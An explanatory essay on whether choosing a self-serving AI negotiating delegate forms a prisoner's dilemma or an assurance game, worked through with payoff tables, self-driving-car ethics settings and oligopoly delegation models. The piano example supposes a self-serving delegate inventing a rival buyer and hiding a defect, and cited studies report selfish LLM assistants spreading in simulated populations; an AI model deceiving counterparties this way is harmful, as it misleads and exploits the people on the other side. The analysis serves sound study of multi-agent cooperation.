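# Is choosing a self-serving AI delegate a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

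## Choosing an AI delegate, and the two games the choice can form

An AI delegate is an AI agent that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, in dealings with others. It might haggle over a price, book a table or bid in an auction. Such delegates already exist. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), copies of the company's Claude model bought and sold belongings for 69 employees.

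A principal's choice of AI delegate also affects how the other side fares. A self-serving delegate pursues its own principal's gain and gives no weight to the other side's losses. A considerate delegate gives some weight to the other side's interests, or cooperates on stated conditions. The choice is a game in the technical sense because each principal's payoff depends on the delegates that all of them choose.

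The choice of a delegate could form either of two well-known games. In a prisoner's dilemma, a self-serving delegate is the best choice for each person whatever the others pick, so everyone picks one and ends up worse off than if nobody had. In an assurance game, it is the best choice only when the others pick one too. Once everyone has a considerate delegate, no one has a reason to switch, though nothing guarantees that people will reach that point.

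### A sale with two delegates

Suppose Ana wants to sell a piano and Ben wants to buy it. Ana would accept as little as 400 euros, and Ben would pay up to 800. Any price in between leaves both of them better off, so they only have to settle how to split the 400-euro difference. Each hands the negotiation to an AI agent.

If Ana's delegate is self-serving, it might invent a rival buyer, keep quiet about a crack in the soundboard and hold out for 790. A conditionally considerate delegate might mention the crack and settle near 600 if Ben's delegate is open about his budget in return, but it would stop being open if Ben's delegate started to bluff. When both delegates are self-serving, they bluff each other, and some sales that would have suited both people fall through.

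Ana and Ben first play the delegate-choice game, in which each makes one move, choosing a delegate. The delegates then play the underlying game, the negotiation, where their moves are offers, disclosures and bluffs. Ana and Ben each receive whatever the negotiation yields for them.

*Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) reports an experiment with this structure. Human participants played a game in which a group must together contribute enough to avert a shared loss. Those in the delegation condition made only one decision, which of five simple programmed agents would play for them, and then watched. One agent never contributed, two always cooperated, and two adjusted their contributions to circumstances. The researchers labelled the agents only with letters so that participants couldn't tell from the names which ones were fair.

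Choosing a delegate and negotiating through one are separate games, and they need not be of the same kind. A delegate may have an incentive to bluff at every turn in a negotiation, but a delegate that bluffs may still be a poor choice, for instance if other people's delegates walk away from bluffers. The payoffs of the delegate-choice game therefore have to come from how the delegates play.

### Loyal to one side

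Ana's self-serving delegate does what she wants and does it well, but it harms Ben. A disloyal delegate, by contrast, fails its own principal. It might sell Ana's piano too cheaply because it misread her instructions or because it favours whichever deal earns the platform a fee.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models this distinction formally. In its delegation game, the agents' actions determine both their own payoffs and their principals' payoffs. A control problem arises when an agent fails to act in line with its principal's preferences, and a cooperation problem arises when the agents fail to work well together. Either problem can come from conflicting preferences or from a lack of skill.

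In the paper's opening example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car that has it to itself and 3 to each car if both take it. The beachfront road is worth 2 to a car alone on it. If each car's preferences match its passenger's exactly, both take the motorway, because switching to the beachfront road would lower a car's payoff from 3 to 2. Both cars serve their passengers faithfully, yet the average payoff is 3, when it would be 4 with one car on each road.

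The loss can be far larger than that. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some two-player games with two actions each, every agent serves its principal perfectly and only one outcome is stable, yet the principals' shortfall can come arbitrarily close to the full gap between their ideal and worst average payoffs. Perfect loyalty on all sides therefore guarantees very little about the result. The model doesn't cover how principals respond to each other's choice of agents, which is the subject of the delegate-choice game.

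*Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) gives the everyday examples of agents that polish a job application or grab scarce event tickets. These agents help their users but hurt rivals who wanted the same job or seat. Hughes, Keeling and colleagues argue in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) that defection (taking a private gain that harms the group) may look rational to an assistant aligned purely with its user. They think assistants could produce a poor outcome for everybody while each acts in its own user's interests.

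This differs from an older worry about selfish machines, described in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), in which a selfish agent competes for itself and may use its resources to create more agents. Ana's delegate doesn't need goals of its own. The selfishness, if that is the right word, belongs to Ana or to whoever set the delegate up for her.

### How considerate delegates could disappear

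If loyal delegates can hurt other people's principals, one might expect self-serving delegates to spread. The argument that they will is an unraveling argument, in which considerate delegates give way one after another as principals react to each other:

1. Most people have considerate delegates. Someone picks a self-serving one, which takes advantage of the others and earns its principal more than a considerate delegate would have.
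2. People whose considerate delegates have met the self-serving one lose by it. They switch to self-serving delegates to protect themselves.
3. Every switch makes it likelier that a remaining considerate delegate will meet a self-serving one, so more people switch, until no considerate delegates are left.
4. Now everyone has a self-serving delegate and there is nobody to take advantage of. Everyone earns less than at the start.

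Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) warn in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* that if agents succeed through aggressive behaviour, competitive pressure could drive whole systems towards poor equilibria. Much of the disagreement about AI delegates is over whether agents do succeed this way.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), Willis, Zhao and colleagues had three language models write strategies for group games under either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" instruction. They then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that combined one model with one instruction. After each round of games, a user compared payoffs with a randomly chosen peer and was more likely to copy the peer's set-up when the gap was larger. When the assistants played in the larger groups, the population converged on mixtures in which Selfish assistants dominated and total welfare was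 low.

This result fits the unraveling argument, but much of the pressure against cooperation came from the design of the games. Willis and colleagues chose games that set individual interest against group interest. In one, a player who contributes gives up 1 and gets back 2 divided by the number of players, which is 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. The assistants were also anonymous to each other and saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not single out a free-rider. The researchers describe their work as mapping the direction of the pressures, not as predicting what would happen in any real deployment.

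The process also requires that people can and do switch delegates. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of dangers from interacting AI systems, distinguishes selection pressure from competitive pressure because competition can exist even where nobody can adapt. If Ana never learns that her delegate did badly, or has only one delegate to choose from, steps 2 and 3 won't happen, however competitive the bargaining is.

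### The two payoff tables

Whether the unraveling starts at all depends on four payoffs. Write R for what a principal gets when both delegates are considerate, T for when only the other side's delegate is considerate, S for when only its own is, and P for when neither is. (The letters stand for reward, temptation, sucker's payoff and punishment.)

A player's best reply is the choice with the highest payoff, given what the others have chosen. A choice is strictly dominant if its payoff is higher than the alternative's whatever the others choose. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices in which each is a best reply to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

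Here is a prisoner's dilemma, with R = 3, T = 5, S = 0 and P = 1. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben picks considerate | Ben picks self-serving |
|---|---|---|
| Ana picks considerate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ana picks self-serving | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben picks a considerate delegate, Ana gets 3 by picking a considerate one and 5 by picking a self-serving one. If Ben picks a self-serving delegate, she gets 0 with a considerate one and 1 with a self-serving one. The self-serving delegate gives her more in both cases, so it is strictly dominant, and because the table is symmetric, it is strictly dominant for Ben too. Both pick it and get 1 each. This is an equilibrium because anyone who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. It is the only one, because when both delegates are considerate, either player can move from 3 to 5 by switching, and when only one is, the player with 0 can move up to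 1.

The prisoner's dilemma dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker came up with the story about prison sentences to make the game easier for an audience of psychologists to understand.

Now change one number. Let T be 2 instead of 5.

| | Ben picks considerate | Ben picks self-serving |
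|---|---|---|
| Ana picks considerate | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Ana picks self-serving | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben picks a considerate delegate, Ana gets 3 from a considerate one and 2 from a self-serving one, so considerate is her best reply. If Ben picks a self-serving delegate, she gets 0 from a considerate one and 1 from a self-serving one, so self-serving is her best reply. Neither choice is therefore dominant. Both people picking considerate delegates (3, 3) is an equilibrium, and so is both picking self-serving ones (1, 1), because in either case a person who switched alone would get 1 less. If their choices differ, each would want to switch, since the person with 0 could get 1 and the person with 2 could get 3. These are therefore the only two equilibria in which each person settles on one delegate, and both people prefer the one with considerate delegates.

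This is the assurance game, also called the stag hunt after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, but any of them can leave to catch a passing hare. A hunter does best to stay if he trusts the others to stay, and to go after the hare if he doubts them. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) treats the story as a prototype of the social contract.

The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) also fixes R at 3, P at 1 and S at 0, and varies T from 1 to 5. The game changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma at T = 3, where exploiting a cooperator yields the same payoff as cooperating with one.

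In the second table, when only Ana's delegate is self-serving, she gets 2 and Ben gets 0. She does better than Ben, but she would have got 3 with a considerate delegate. So evidence that self-serving delegates beat considerate ones head to head does not show that T is greater than R. Showing that requires comparing Ana's payoffs with each kind of delegate while Ben's delegate stays considerate.

### Gain and protection

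The unraveling argument makes three separate claims about the payoffs in the tables. Someone gains by exploiting considerate delegates (T > R), people who face a self-serving delegate do better with one of their own (P > S), and everyone ends up worse off than at the start (R > P). Together, these claims give the prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. If exploitation brings no gain, so that R > T, but the other two claims still hold, the game is an assurance game, in which the only reason to choose a self-serving delegate is protection against other people's.

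*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026), which tests software players in both games, describes the difference similarly. In the stag hunt, a player will risk cooperating only if it is confident enough that the other intends to cooperate. The difficulty in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is that a player is torn between cooperating with the other and exploiting it.

In an assurance game, nobody gains by switching to a self-serving delegate while everyone else has a considerate one. The unraveling can still start in other ways, such as when a provider ships self-serving delegates by default or enough people expect others to choose them. The remaining people may then switch to protect themselves, and everyone can end up at 1, 1 without anyone having profited from exploitation.

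### Whether trust can be enough

Trust alone is enough to make a considerate delegate the best choice in the assurance game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ana is certain that Ben's delegate will be considerate. In the assurance game, her best reply is to choose a considerate delegate too. In the prisoner's dilemma, she gets 5 by choosing a self-serving delegate and only 3 by choosing a considerate one. Unless she cares about Ben for his own sake, she will choose the considerate one only if something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty or a binding agreement.

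Mistaking either game for the other does harm. If people take a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game, they will try to build trust, and the people who respond to it will be the easiest to exploit. If they take an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma, Ana will conclude that Ben is bound to pick a self-serving delegate, and her best reply is to pick one too. Ben will reason the same way about her, so his choice will seem to confirm her conclusion.

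## How to test whether the self-serving delegate is dominant

To tell the games apart, it is enough to compare a principal's payoffs from its own two options, once for each delegate the other side could choose.

1. Suppose the other side has a considerate delegate. Compute T − R, the gain from exploiting it.
2. Suppose the other side has a self-serving delegate. Compute P − S, the loss the principal avoids by not leaving itself open to exploitation.
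3. Look at the signs. If both differences are positive, the self-serving delegate is strictly dominant. If either is negative, it isn't.

Researchers call T − R "greed" and P − S "fear". The labels go back at least to Clyde Coombs's *A Reparameterization of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (1973), which used them for two reasons a player might defect. Michael Macy and Andreas Flache later used them to classify games in *Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2002). Both words describe differences in payoffs, not the emotions of whoever chooses the delegate.

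The two signs can combine in four ways:

| | Fear is positive (P > S) | Fear is negative (S > P) |
|---|---|---|
| Greed is positive (T > R) | Prisoner's dilemma: self-serving is dominant | Chicken: the best reply is the opposite of the other side's choice |
| Greed is negative (R > T) | Assurance game: the best reply is to match the other side's choice | Considerate is dominant |

In the prisoner's dilemma table for Ana and Ben, greed is 5 − 3 = 2 and fear is 1 − 0 = 1. In the assurance table, greed is 2 − 3 = −1 and fear is still 1.

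In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and swerving is embarrassing but crashing is worse. Suppose two self-serving delegates always bluff until the sale collapses, while a considerate delegate facing a self-serving one still makes a deal on the piano, though at a bad price. The payoffs might then be R = 3, T = 5, S = 1 and P = 0, so greed is 2 and fear is −1. Ana does better with a self-serving delegate if Ben's is considerate, but with a considerate one if Ben's is self-serving. There are two equilibria in which each person settles on one delegate, and in both, one person chooses a self-serving delegate and the other a considerate one.

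If T also drops to 2 because considerate delegates walk away from bluffers, both differences are negative. Ana and Ben each do better with a considerate delegate, whatever the other chooses.

The signs show which choice is dominant, but whether the result is bad depends on how R compares with P. Suppose R were only 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma table, perhaps because considerate delegates waste so much time on courtesies that few sales go through. The self-serving delegate would still be dominant, but Ana and Ben would each get 1 from it instead of 0.5. Game theorists call this deadlock, and neither player in it has a reason to want considerate delegates.

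### What "everyone else has one" establishes

A firm might say that it needs a ruthless agent because everyone else has one. This argument covers only the case where the other side's delegate is self-serving, so at most it shows that P > S. It doesn't show whether T > R, because that comparison applies when the other side's delegate is considerate. Fear (P − S) is 1 in both of Ana and Ben's tables, so the firm could be right and still be in an assurance game.

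The test is whether a firm would still want a self-serving delegate if every other firm's delegate were considerate. Observing a market full of self-serving delegates doesn't help answer this, because such a market is an equilibrium in both games. The answer can be hard to find where considerate delegates don't exist yet, so someone has to run a trial or derive it from the game the delegates play.

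Asking firms whether they would give up their ruthless agents if all the others did too doesn't distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game. A firm in a prisoner's dilemma would also say yes, since it prefers 3 to 1. Its answer shows only that R > P, not whether it would keep its considerate agent once the others had switched and nobody was checking.

### From two principals to a large population

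Most principals will deal with many others, and some of those will have considerate delegates while others won't. Let x be the share of considerate delegates in a large population, and suppose each delegate meets the others at random. A considerate delegate then earns R with probability x and S otherwise, and a self-serving one earns T with probability x and P otherwise:

- considerate: xR + (1 − x)S
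- self-serving: xT + (1 − x)P

Each expression is a straight line when plotted against x. With the numbers from the two tables, the considerate line is the same in both games, because R and S are the same:

| Share of considerate delegates (x) | Considerate, either game | Self-serving, assurance game | Self-serving, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2 |
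| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma the self-serving line lies above the considerate one all the way across, and the gap grows from 1 to 2 as considerate delegates become more common. In the assurance game the lines cross. To find where, subtract the self-serving payoff from the considerate one, which gives x(R − T) − (1 − x)(P − S), and set the result to zero. Solving for x gives the critical share:

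x* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

For the assurance table, the break-even share of considerate delegates is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. A principal earns more with a considerate delegate if the share is above one half, and more with a self-serving one if it is below.

The formula also shows how much the sizes of the differences matter. If T were 2.9 instead of 2, the game would still be an assurance game, but the critical share would be 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91. A considerate delegate would pay only if more than nine in ten of the others were considerate, which in practice might be hard to tell from a prisoner's dilemma. If instead T stayed at 2 and S rose to 0.9, so that exploitation hardly hurt, the critical share would fall to about 0.09. (Whether the critical share is above or below one half also decides which equilibrium is "risk dominant", a standard criterion for predicting where players will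 end up.)

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the formula gives 1 / (−2 + 1) = −1, so the lines don't cross at any possible share. With the chicken payoffs above, it gives 1/3, but the lines cross the other way round. Considerate delegates do better than self-serving ones when they are rare and worse when they are common, so a population that adjusts will drift towards one third considerate and stay there.

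All of this assumes that delegates meet at random and deal in pairs. In larger groups, the payoffs may follow curves, which can cross more than once. The self-serving delegate is then strictly dominant only if it has a higher payoff than the considerate delegate for every possible number of considerate delegates among the others.

### Whose payoffs count, and in what units

The table should list the principals' payoffs, because the principals make the choice. It should exclude a delegate's score on its own training objective and the profit of the company that sells it, unless that company is choosing. Deciding what a principal's payoff includes is harder, since Ana cares about the price of her piano but may also care about how she got it.

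The economist Amartya Sen's *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967) distinguishes an isolation problem from an assurance problem in a discussion of how much people should save for future generations. Suppose each person would like everyone, including themselves, to save more. In the isolation problem, which is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, each person still prefers not to save more, whatever the others do, so an agreement to save more holds only if someone enforces it. In the assurance problem, each person is willing to save more if they are confident that the others will. People in the two situations can have the same incomes and savings options and differ only in how they rank the outcomes.

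So a prisoner's dilemma in money can be an assurance game in preferences. Suppose Ana dislikes taking advantage of people who deal with her openly, and having her delegate do it bothers her as much as losing 3 units of money would. Then T drops from 5 to 2, which turns the prisoner's dilemma table into the assurance table. Any dislike worth more than 2, the size of greed, would be enough. Ana doesn't mind bluffing someone who is also bluffing, so P stays at 1 and she still wants a self-serving delegate if Ben has one.

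Suppose instead that Ana is kind in general and adds half of Ben's money to her own payoff, whatever he does. Then R becomes 4.5, T becomes 5, S becomes 2.5 and P becomes 1.5. Greed is 0.5 and fear is −1, which makes the game chicken. Ana would now rather let Ben's delegate exploit hers than have both of them bluff. If she counted 80 per cent of his money, greed and fear would both be negative and a considerate delegate would be dominant. With these payoffs, no amount of general kindness produces an assurance game. That requires a dislike of exploiting considerate people in particular, so knowing that people have social preferences isn't enough to tell which game results.

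An obvious objection is that people describe themselves as fairer than they are. It is easy to say in a survey that one would never exploit anybody, and the preference may not hold when real money is at stake. Surveys about self-driving cars show how unreliable it can be to infer preferences from such answers. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Moral Science Behind Self-Driving Cars* describes six online surveys by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, with nearly 2,000 participants in all. People tended to agree that everyone would be better off if cars minimised casualties. But *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm, 2018) recounts that they tended to favour a car that would save them when asked what they would want to use themselves. If the surveys had asked only the general question, respondents would have seemed far more considerate than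 their answers about their own cars suggested.

Nyholm is wary of resting ethical arguments on such answers because most people have little experience of self-driving cars and will probably change their minds once they have some. The surveys also record preferences without asking anyone to justify them, and the preferences are inconsistent, since not everybody can be the exception. He is criticizing the use of surveys to decide how cars should behave, but his point about experience applies equally to predicting what people will buy. It seems safest to run the test on money or other material stakes first, and then ask how strong a dislike of exploitation would have to be to change the answer.

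### Cars that protect their own passengers

The best-known claim that such a choice is a prisoner's dilemma is also about self-driving cars. A self-driving car is a delegate in a crash, because it decides on its passenger's behalf who bears the danger. Some philosophers and lawyers think owners should control how the car makes that decision. Nyholm cites Jason Millar, who thinks the car should be a "proxy" for its owner's ethical outlook, and Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues, who propose an "ethical knob" that the user can turn. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that a personal ethics setting would most likely lead to a prisoner's dilemma, and that everyone would be better off with a single mandatory setting.

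The slide presentation *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) gives the example behind the argument. Three people travel in two cars, and each person is equally likely to be in either car. In a dilemma, one person dies if the cars minimise harm, and an expected 1.5 people die if each car protects its own passengers. Spread evenly over the three people, the risk of dying is one in three when everyone's car is considerate and one in two when everyone's car is self-serving. Each person is therefore better off when all the cars are considerate than when all are self-serving (R > P).

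That comparison doesn't show that the selfish setting is dominant, because it covers only the cases where everybody has the same setting. The test also needs the mixed cases. Suppose that one car carries one person and the other carries two, and that in each dilemma one of the cars, equally likely to be either, has to determine whose passengers die. This reproduces both of the figures in the example. Johanna, the driver in Pan's slides, then faces these chances of dying:

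| | The others' cars minimise harm | The others' cars protect their own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna's car minimises harm | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Johanna's car protects her | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Her setting matters only when her car decides and she is alone in it. Her car decides half the time and she is alone one time in three, so this happens in one dilemma out of six. A harm-minimising car then sacrifices her to save the other two people, while a self-protective car saves her. When she has a companion, both settings save her car.

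If the payoff is the chance of survival, greed is 5/6 − 2/3 = 1/6 and fear is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Both are positive, so the selfish setting is strictly dominant. Because R > P as well, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, as Gogoll and Müller claimed. Greed and fear are also equal, so the selfish setting gives Johanna the same advantage however many other people choose it. The two payoff lines are therefore parallel, and there is no critical share.

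The greed step is essential to showing dominance, but it is easy to omit from a summary. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović describes the argument as a process in which people with moral settings realise that selfish people are taking advantage of them and eventually switch. That process alone establishes only fear, so it would fit an assurance game equally well. Pan's version includes the greed step, because Johanna has a strong reason to choose the selfish setting even if she believes that everyone else's car minimises harm.

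The survey answers support the same conclusion. People who want other cars to minimise harm and their own car to save them rank T above R. Bracanović also cites a poll in which 64 per cent of participants said they would sacrifice even a child to save themselves. These are only stated preferences, but people have less reason to invent an unflattering preference than a noble one.

A dislike of exploiting others would have to be very strong to turn this into an assurance game. In the one case in six where the setting matters, the selfish car saves Johanna by letting two people die, so she would have to prefer her own death to surviving that way. Real settings might involve smaller stakes, such as how much room to leave a cyclist at some extra risk to the passenger. Krügel measured preferences in such situations in a representative survey in Germany, using an interactive display of traffic scenes.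 Participants were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users, which suggests that the dilemma may be weaker when cars distribute risks than when they choose who dies. People would plausibly give up a little safety more readily than their lives, though the participants' answers are ones that make them look good.

The payoffs also depend on nobody knowing in advance which car they will be in. Suppose Johanna always drives alone and everyone she meets has a companion. If all cars minimise harm, she dies in every such dilemma. If all cars protect their passengers, she dies in half of them. For her, P > R, so she has no reason to want everyone to adopt the considerate setting. Someone who always travels with a companion and meets only lone drivers has the opposite interest. Her own setting makes no difference to her, because either one saves her car. The prisoner's dilemma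 therefore holds for people who sometimes travel alone and sometimes don't, and whose risks roughly even out.

Pedestrians raise a similar difficulty. In a hypothetical case quoted by Bracanović, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan imagine two companies whose cars each eliminate 80 per cent of fatalities. One company's cars split the remaining deaths equally between passengers and pedestrians, and the other's split them nine to one in the passengers' favour. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan expect buyers to flock to the second company. If everyone does, buyers who rarely walk anywhere are safer than before, and the additional deaths are all among pedestrians. Such buyers are harming another group without losing anything themselves, so they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma with each other, and trusting each other more wouldn't prevent the harm.

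The published objections mostly dispute the proposed remedy, a mandatory ethics setting, rather than the payoffs. Bracanović accepts that a mandatory harm-minimising setting would lead to fewer deaths than either free choice or cars with no ethics settings. He rejects it because it takes life-and-death decisions away from individuals and uses some people merely as a means to save others. He thinks a majority vote wouldn't resolve these objections, since a majority can be wrong about what is right. He would prefer cars that can't choose between lives. Someone could accept all of his objections and still think that free choice leads to a prisoner's dilemma. His own proposal would also need enforcing if some manufacturer offered a self-protective setting, because an owner could still gain by choosing it.

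One of Bracanović's arguments does bear on the payoffs. He compares the mandatory setting to a "survival lottery", John Harris's thought experiment in which a computer picks healthy people at random and doctors kill them for their organs. More people would survive overall, but everyone would live in fear of being picked. If harm-minimising cars frightened people in the same way, R would be lower than the death figures imply. If it fell below P, the game would be deadlock instead of a prisoner's dilemma. Bracanović doesn't claim to have shown that people would be so afraid, and he acknowledges the counterargument that ordinary car accidents don't cause widespread terror, so safer cars might cause even less. R seems unlikely to fall that far, since the survey participants tended to think that everyone would be better off with cars that minimise casualties.

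Nyholm suggests a middle ground between free choice and a single setting, in which the law sets boundaries for all cars but allows owners to be more altruistic than the boundaries require. He thinks this could make it easier to hold owners responsible for what their cars do. It would also stop people from choosing settings based on racist views, a risk that led the philosopher Patrick Lin to call free choice a "terrible idea". But nearly all of the change in the payoffs would come from the boundaries. Greed and fear would still favour the most self-protective setting the law allowed, and an owner who cared only about surviving would choose it.

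## Working out the payoffs from the game the delegates play

A self-driving car's ethics setting fixes what the car will do in a crash, so choosing a setting amounts to choosing the car's move in advance. Johanna's payoffs therefore followed directly from the crash. Most delegates are less predictable. A bargaining agent and its opponent adjust to each other, so the payoffs from choosing an agent can follow a different pattern from the payoffs of any single move it makes.

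In the simplest case, two delegates play a prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from Ana and Ben's table. The considerate delegate always cooperates, the self-serving one always defects, and neither can tell which type the other is. The payoffs for choosing delegates are then the same as the payoffs for choosing moves, so choosing a delegate is also a prisoner's dilemma. Choosing the self-serving delegate is strictly dominant because defecting is.

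This case also assumes that delegates meet at random and that each principal's delegate is independent of everyone else's. If delegates react to each other, meet repeatedly, tend to meet their own kind or share a provider, the four payoffs have to be recalculated, and the result can be a different game.

### Firms that compete on quantity

Economists studied the choice of delegates long before AI agents existed, treating company managers as the delegates. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, asked whether an owner who cares only about profit should tell a manager to maximise profit. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm*, and Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, studied the same problem. In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners first set their managers' incentives, and the managers then compete, knowing each other's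 incentives.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. Each firm's delegate decides how much to sell, and the market price is 1 minus the total quantity. A plain delegate maximises its firm's profit. An aggressive delegate acts as if each unit cost 1/5 less than it really does. An owner could produce this behaviour with a bonus of 1/5 for every unit sold. Fanti, Gori and Sodini attribute this kind of contract to Vickers in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*.

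Neither delegate gives any weight to the rival's losses, so neither is considerate in the usual sense. The plain delegate, the milder of the two, takes the considerate delegate's place in the table.

Let c be the unit cost a delegate acts on, which is 0 for a plain delegate and −1/5 for an aggressive one. Let c′ be the same figure for its rival. If the rival sells q′, the delegate chooses the q that maximises (1 − q − q′ − c)q, which is q = (1 − q′ − c)/2. The rival's delegate solves the same problem from its side. Solving the two equations together gives:

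- quantity: q = (1 − 2c + c′)/3
- price: (1 + c + c′)/3

If both delegates are plain, each firm sells 1/3 at a price of 1/3 and earns 1/9. If only one is aggressive, it sells 7/15 and the plain one sells 4/15, at a price of 4/15. If both are aggressive, each sells 2/5 at a price of 1/5 and earns 2/25. Multiplying the profits by 900 gives whole numbers:

| Own firm's profit × 900 | Rival's delegate is plain | Rival's delegate is aggressive |
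|---|---|---|
| Own delegate is plain | R = 100 | S = 64 |
| Own delegate is aggressive | T = 112 | P = 72 |

Greed (12) and fear (8) are both positive, so choosing the aggressive delegate is strictly dominant. Each firm would earn more if both chose plain delegates, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

The aggressive delegate raises its owner's profit because it makes the rival sell less. A plain delegate that knows it faces an aggressive one expects a low price and cuts its own sales from 1/3 to 4/15. The aggressive delegate is in a sense disloyal, since it sells more than would maximise its owner's profit given the rival's quantity. Its owner still earns more than with a delegate that faithfully maximised profit. Fershtman and Judd write that each firm wants the other firm's manager, but not its own, to be cooperative.

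The figure of 1/5 comes from their model. If both delegates act on a discount of 1/5, neither owner can gain by making its own delegate more or less aggressive. The pressure to choose an aggressive delegate eventually fades as the number of firms grows, because each firm has less influence over the others. In this example, owners settle on a discount of about 0.09 with ten firms and 0.01 with a hundred. Fershtman and Judd prove that as the number of firms approaches infinity, owners tell their managers to maximise profit. So this reason for choosing an aggressive delegate matters mainly in markets with few competitors.

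#### A delegate that doesn't back down

The dilemma also depends on the alternative to the aggressive delegate. Fershtman and Judd discuss contracts that require a manager to produce a fixed quantity. Suppose an owner can choose either the aggressive delegate or a stubborn one that always sells 1/3. An aggressive delegate that meets a stubborn one sells 13/30, which pushes the price down to 7/30. The aggressive delegate then earns 91 and the stubborn one earns 70 (again multiplied by 900). Two stubborn delegates earn 100 each, and two aggressive ones still earn 72 each.

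Greed is now 91 − 100 = −9 and fear is 72 − 70 = 2, so this is an assurance game with a critical share of 2/11. The market and the aggressive delegate are the same as before. The game changed from a prisoner's dilemma only because the milder delegate no longer gives way.

Fershtman and Judd doubt that owners would give such orders. Demand is uncertain when owners write the contracts, and a manager who must sell exactly 1/3 can't respond to it. In their model, owners can't observe demand, so they can't write a different order for each level of demand. An owner whose software can adjust the quantity to demand might avoid much of this problem, as long as the software doesn't also respond to the rival's aggressiveness.

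The owners may also escape the prisoner's dilemma if they can revise the contracts. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* (Merzoni, 2008) analyses a similar quantity contest with one round of renegotiation before the managers compete. The prisoner's dilemma outcome is still an equilibrium, but so are some better outcomes, including the one that maximises the firms' joint profit. If one owner switches to a more aggressive contract, the other firm's manager stands to lose and calls for a renegotiation, which makes the switch unprofitable.

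### Firms that compete on price

Now suppose the firms sell similar but not identical products and compete by setting prices. The quantity each firm sells is 1 minus its own price plus half the other firm's price, and production again costs nothing. A tough delegate maximises profit. A soft delegate acts as if each unit cost 0.1 to produce, so it charges more.

If a delegate acts on a unit cost of c and its rival on c′, solving the two delegates' problems together gives a price of (10 + 8c + 2c′)/15. Two tough delegates charge about 0.667 each, and two soft ones charge about 0.733. When a soft delegate meets a tough one, the soft one charges 0.72 and the tough one 0.68. The profits, multiplied by 10,000 and rounded, are:

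| Own firm's profit × 10,000 | Rival's delegate is soft | Rival's delegate is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Own delegate is soft | R = 4644 | S = 4464 |
| Own delegate is tough | T = 4624 | P = 4444 |

Greed and fear are both −20, so the soft delegate is strictly dominant. Both owners choose it and earn more than they would with tough delegates. The owners don't need to trust each other, and nobody has to enforce an agreement.

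As in Ana and Ben's assurance game, the delegate that earns more head to head isn't necessarily the better choice. When a tough delegate meets a soft one, the tough one earns 4624 and the soft one earns 4464. But if the soft delegate's owner switched to a tough one, that owner would get only 4444.

The games differ because rivals respond differently. When one firm commits to selling more, its rival does best to sell less, which makes aggression profitable. Restraint is profitable when firms compete on price, because if one commits to a higher price, the other does best to raise its price too. Fanti and colleagues point out that both results reverse if the products are complements, like printers and ink, instead of substitutes. The payoffs therefore depend on what the AI agents control and how the products are related.

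Owners of real firms may take this into account. Aggarwal and Samwick (1996), in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, argued that the need to soften competition could explain why executives' contracts contain surprisingly weak incentives.

Both market examples assume that each delegate knows what kind of delegate the other is. Suppose a tough delegate takes its soft rival for a tough one and keeps its price at 0.667. The soft delegate then earns about 4419, which is less than the 4444 a tough delegate would have earned. Similarly, in the quantity contest, an aggressive delegate earns only 91 from a plain one that takes it for plain and goes on selling 1/3. Without this knowledge, neither delegate has the advantage that made it dominant. (Fershtman, Judd and Ehud Kalai later showed how far observable contracts can support cooperation.)

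#### Cooperation at the buyers' expense

The word "cooperative" can also mislead in these markets, because the buyers have no delegate in the game. In the quantity contest, two aggressive delegates bring the price down from 1/3 to 1/5. In the units of the first table, the firms' combined profit falls from 200 to 144. The buyers gain more than the firms lose, as their surplus (the most they would have paid minus what they do pay) rises from 200 to 288.

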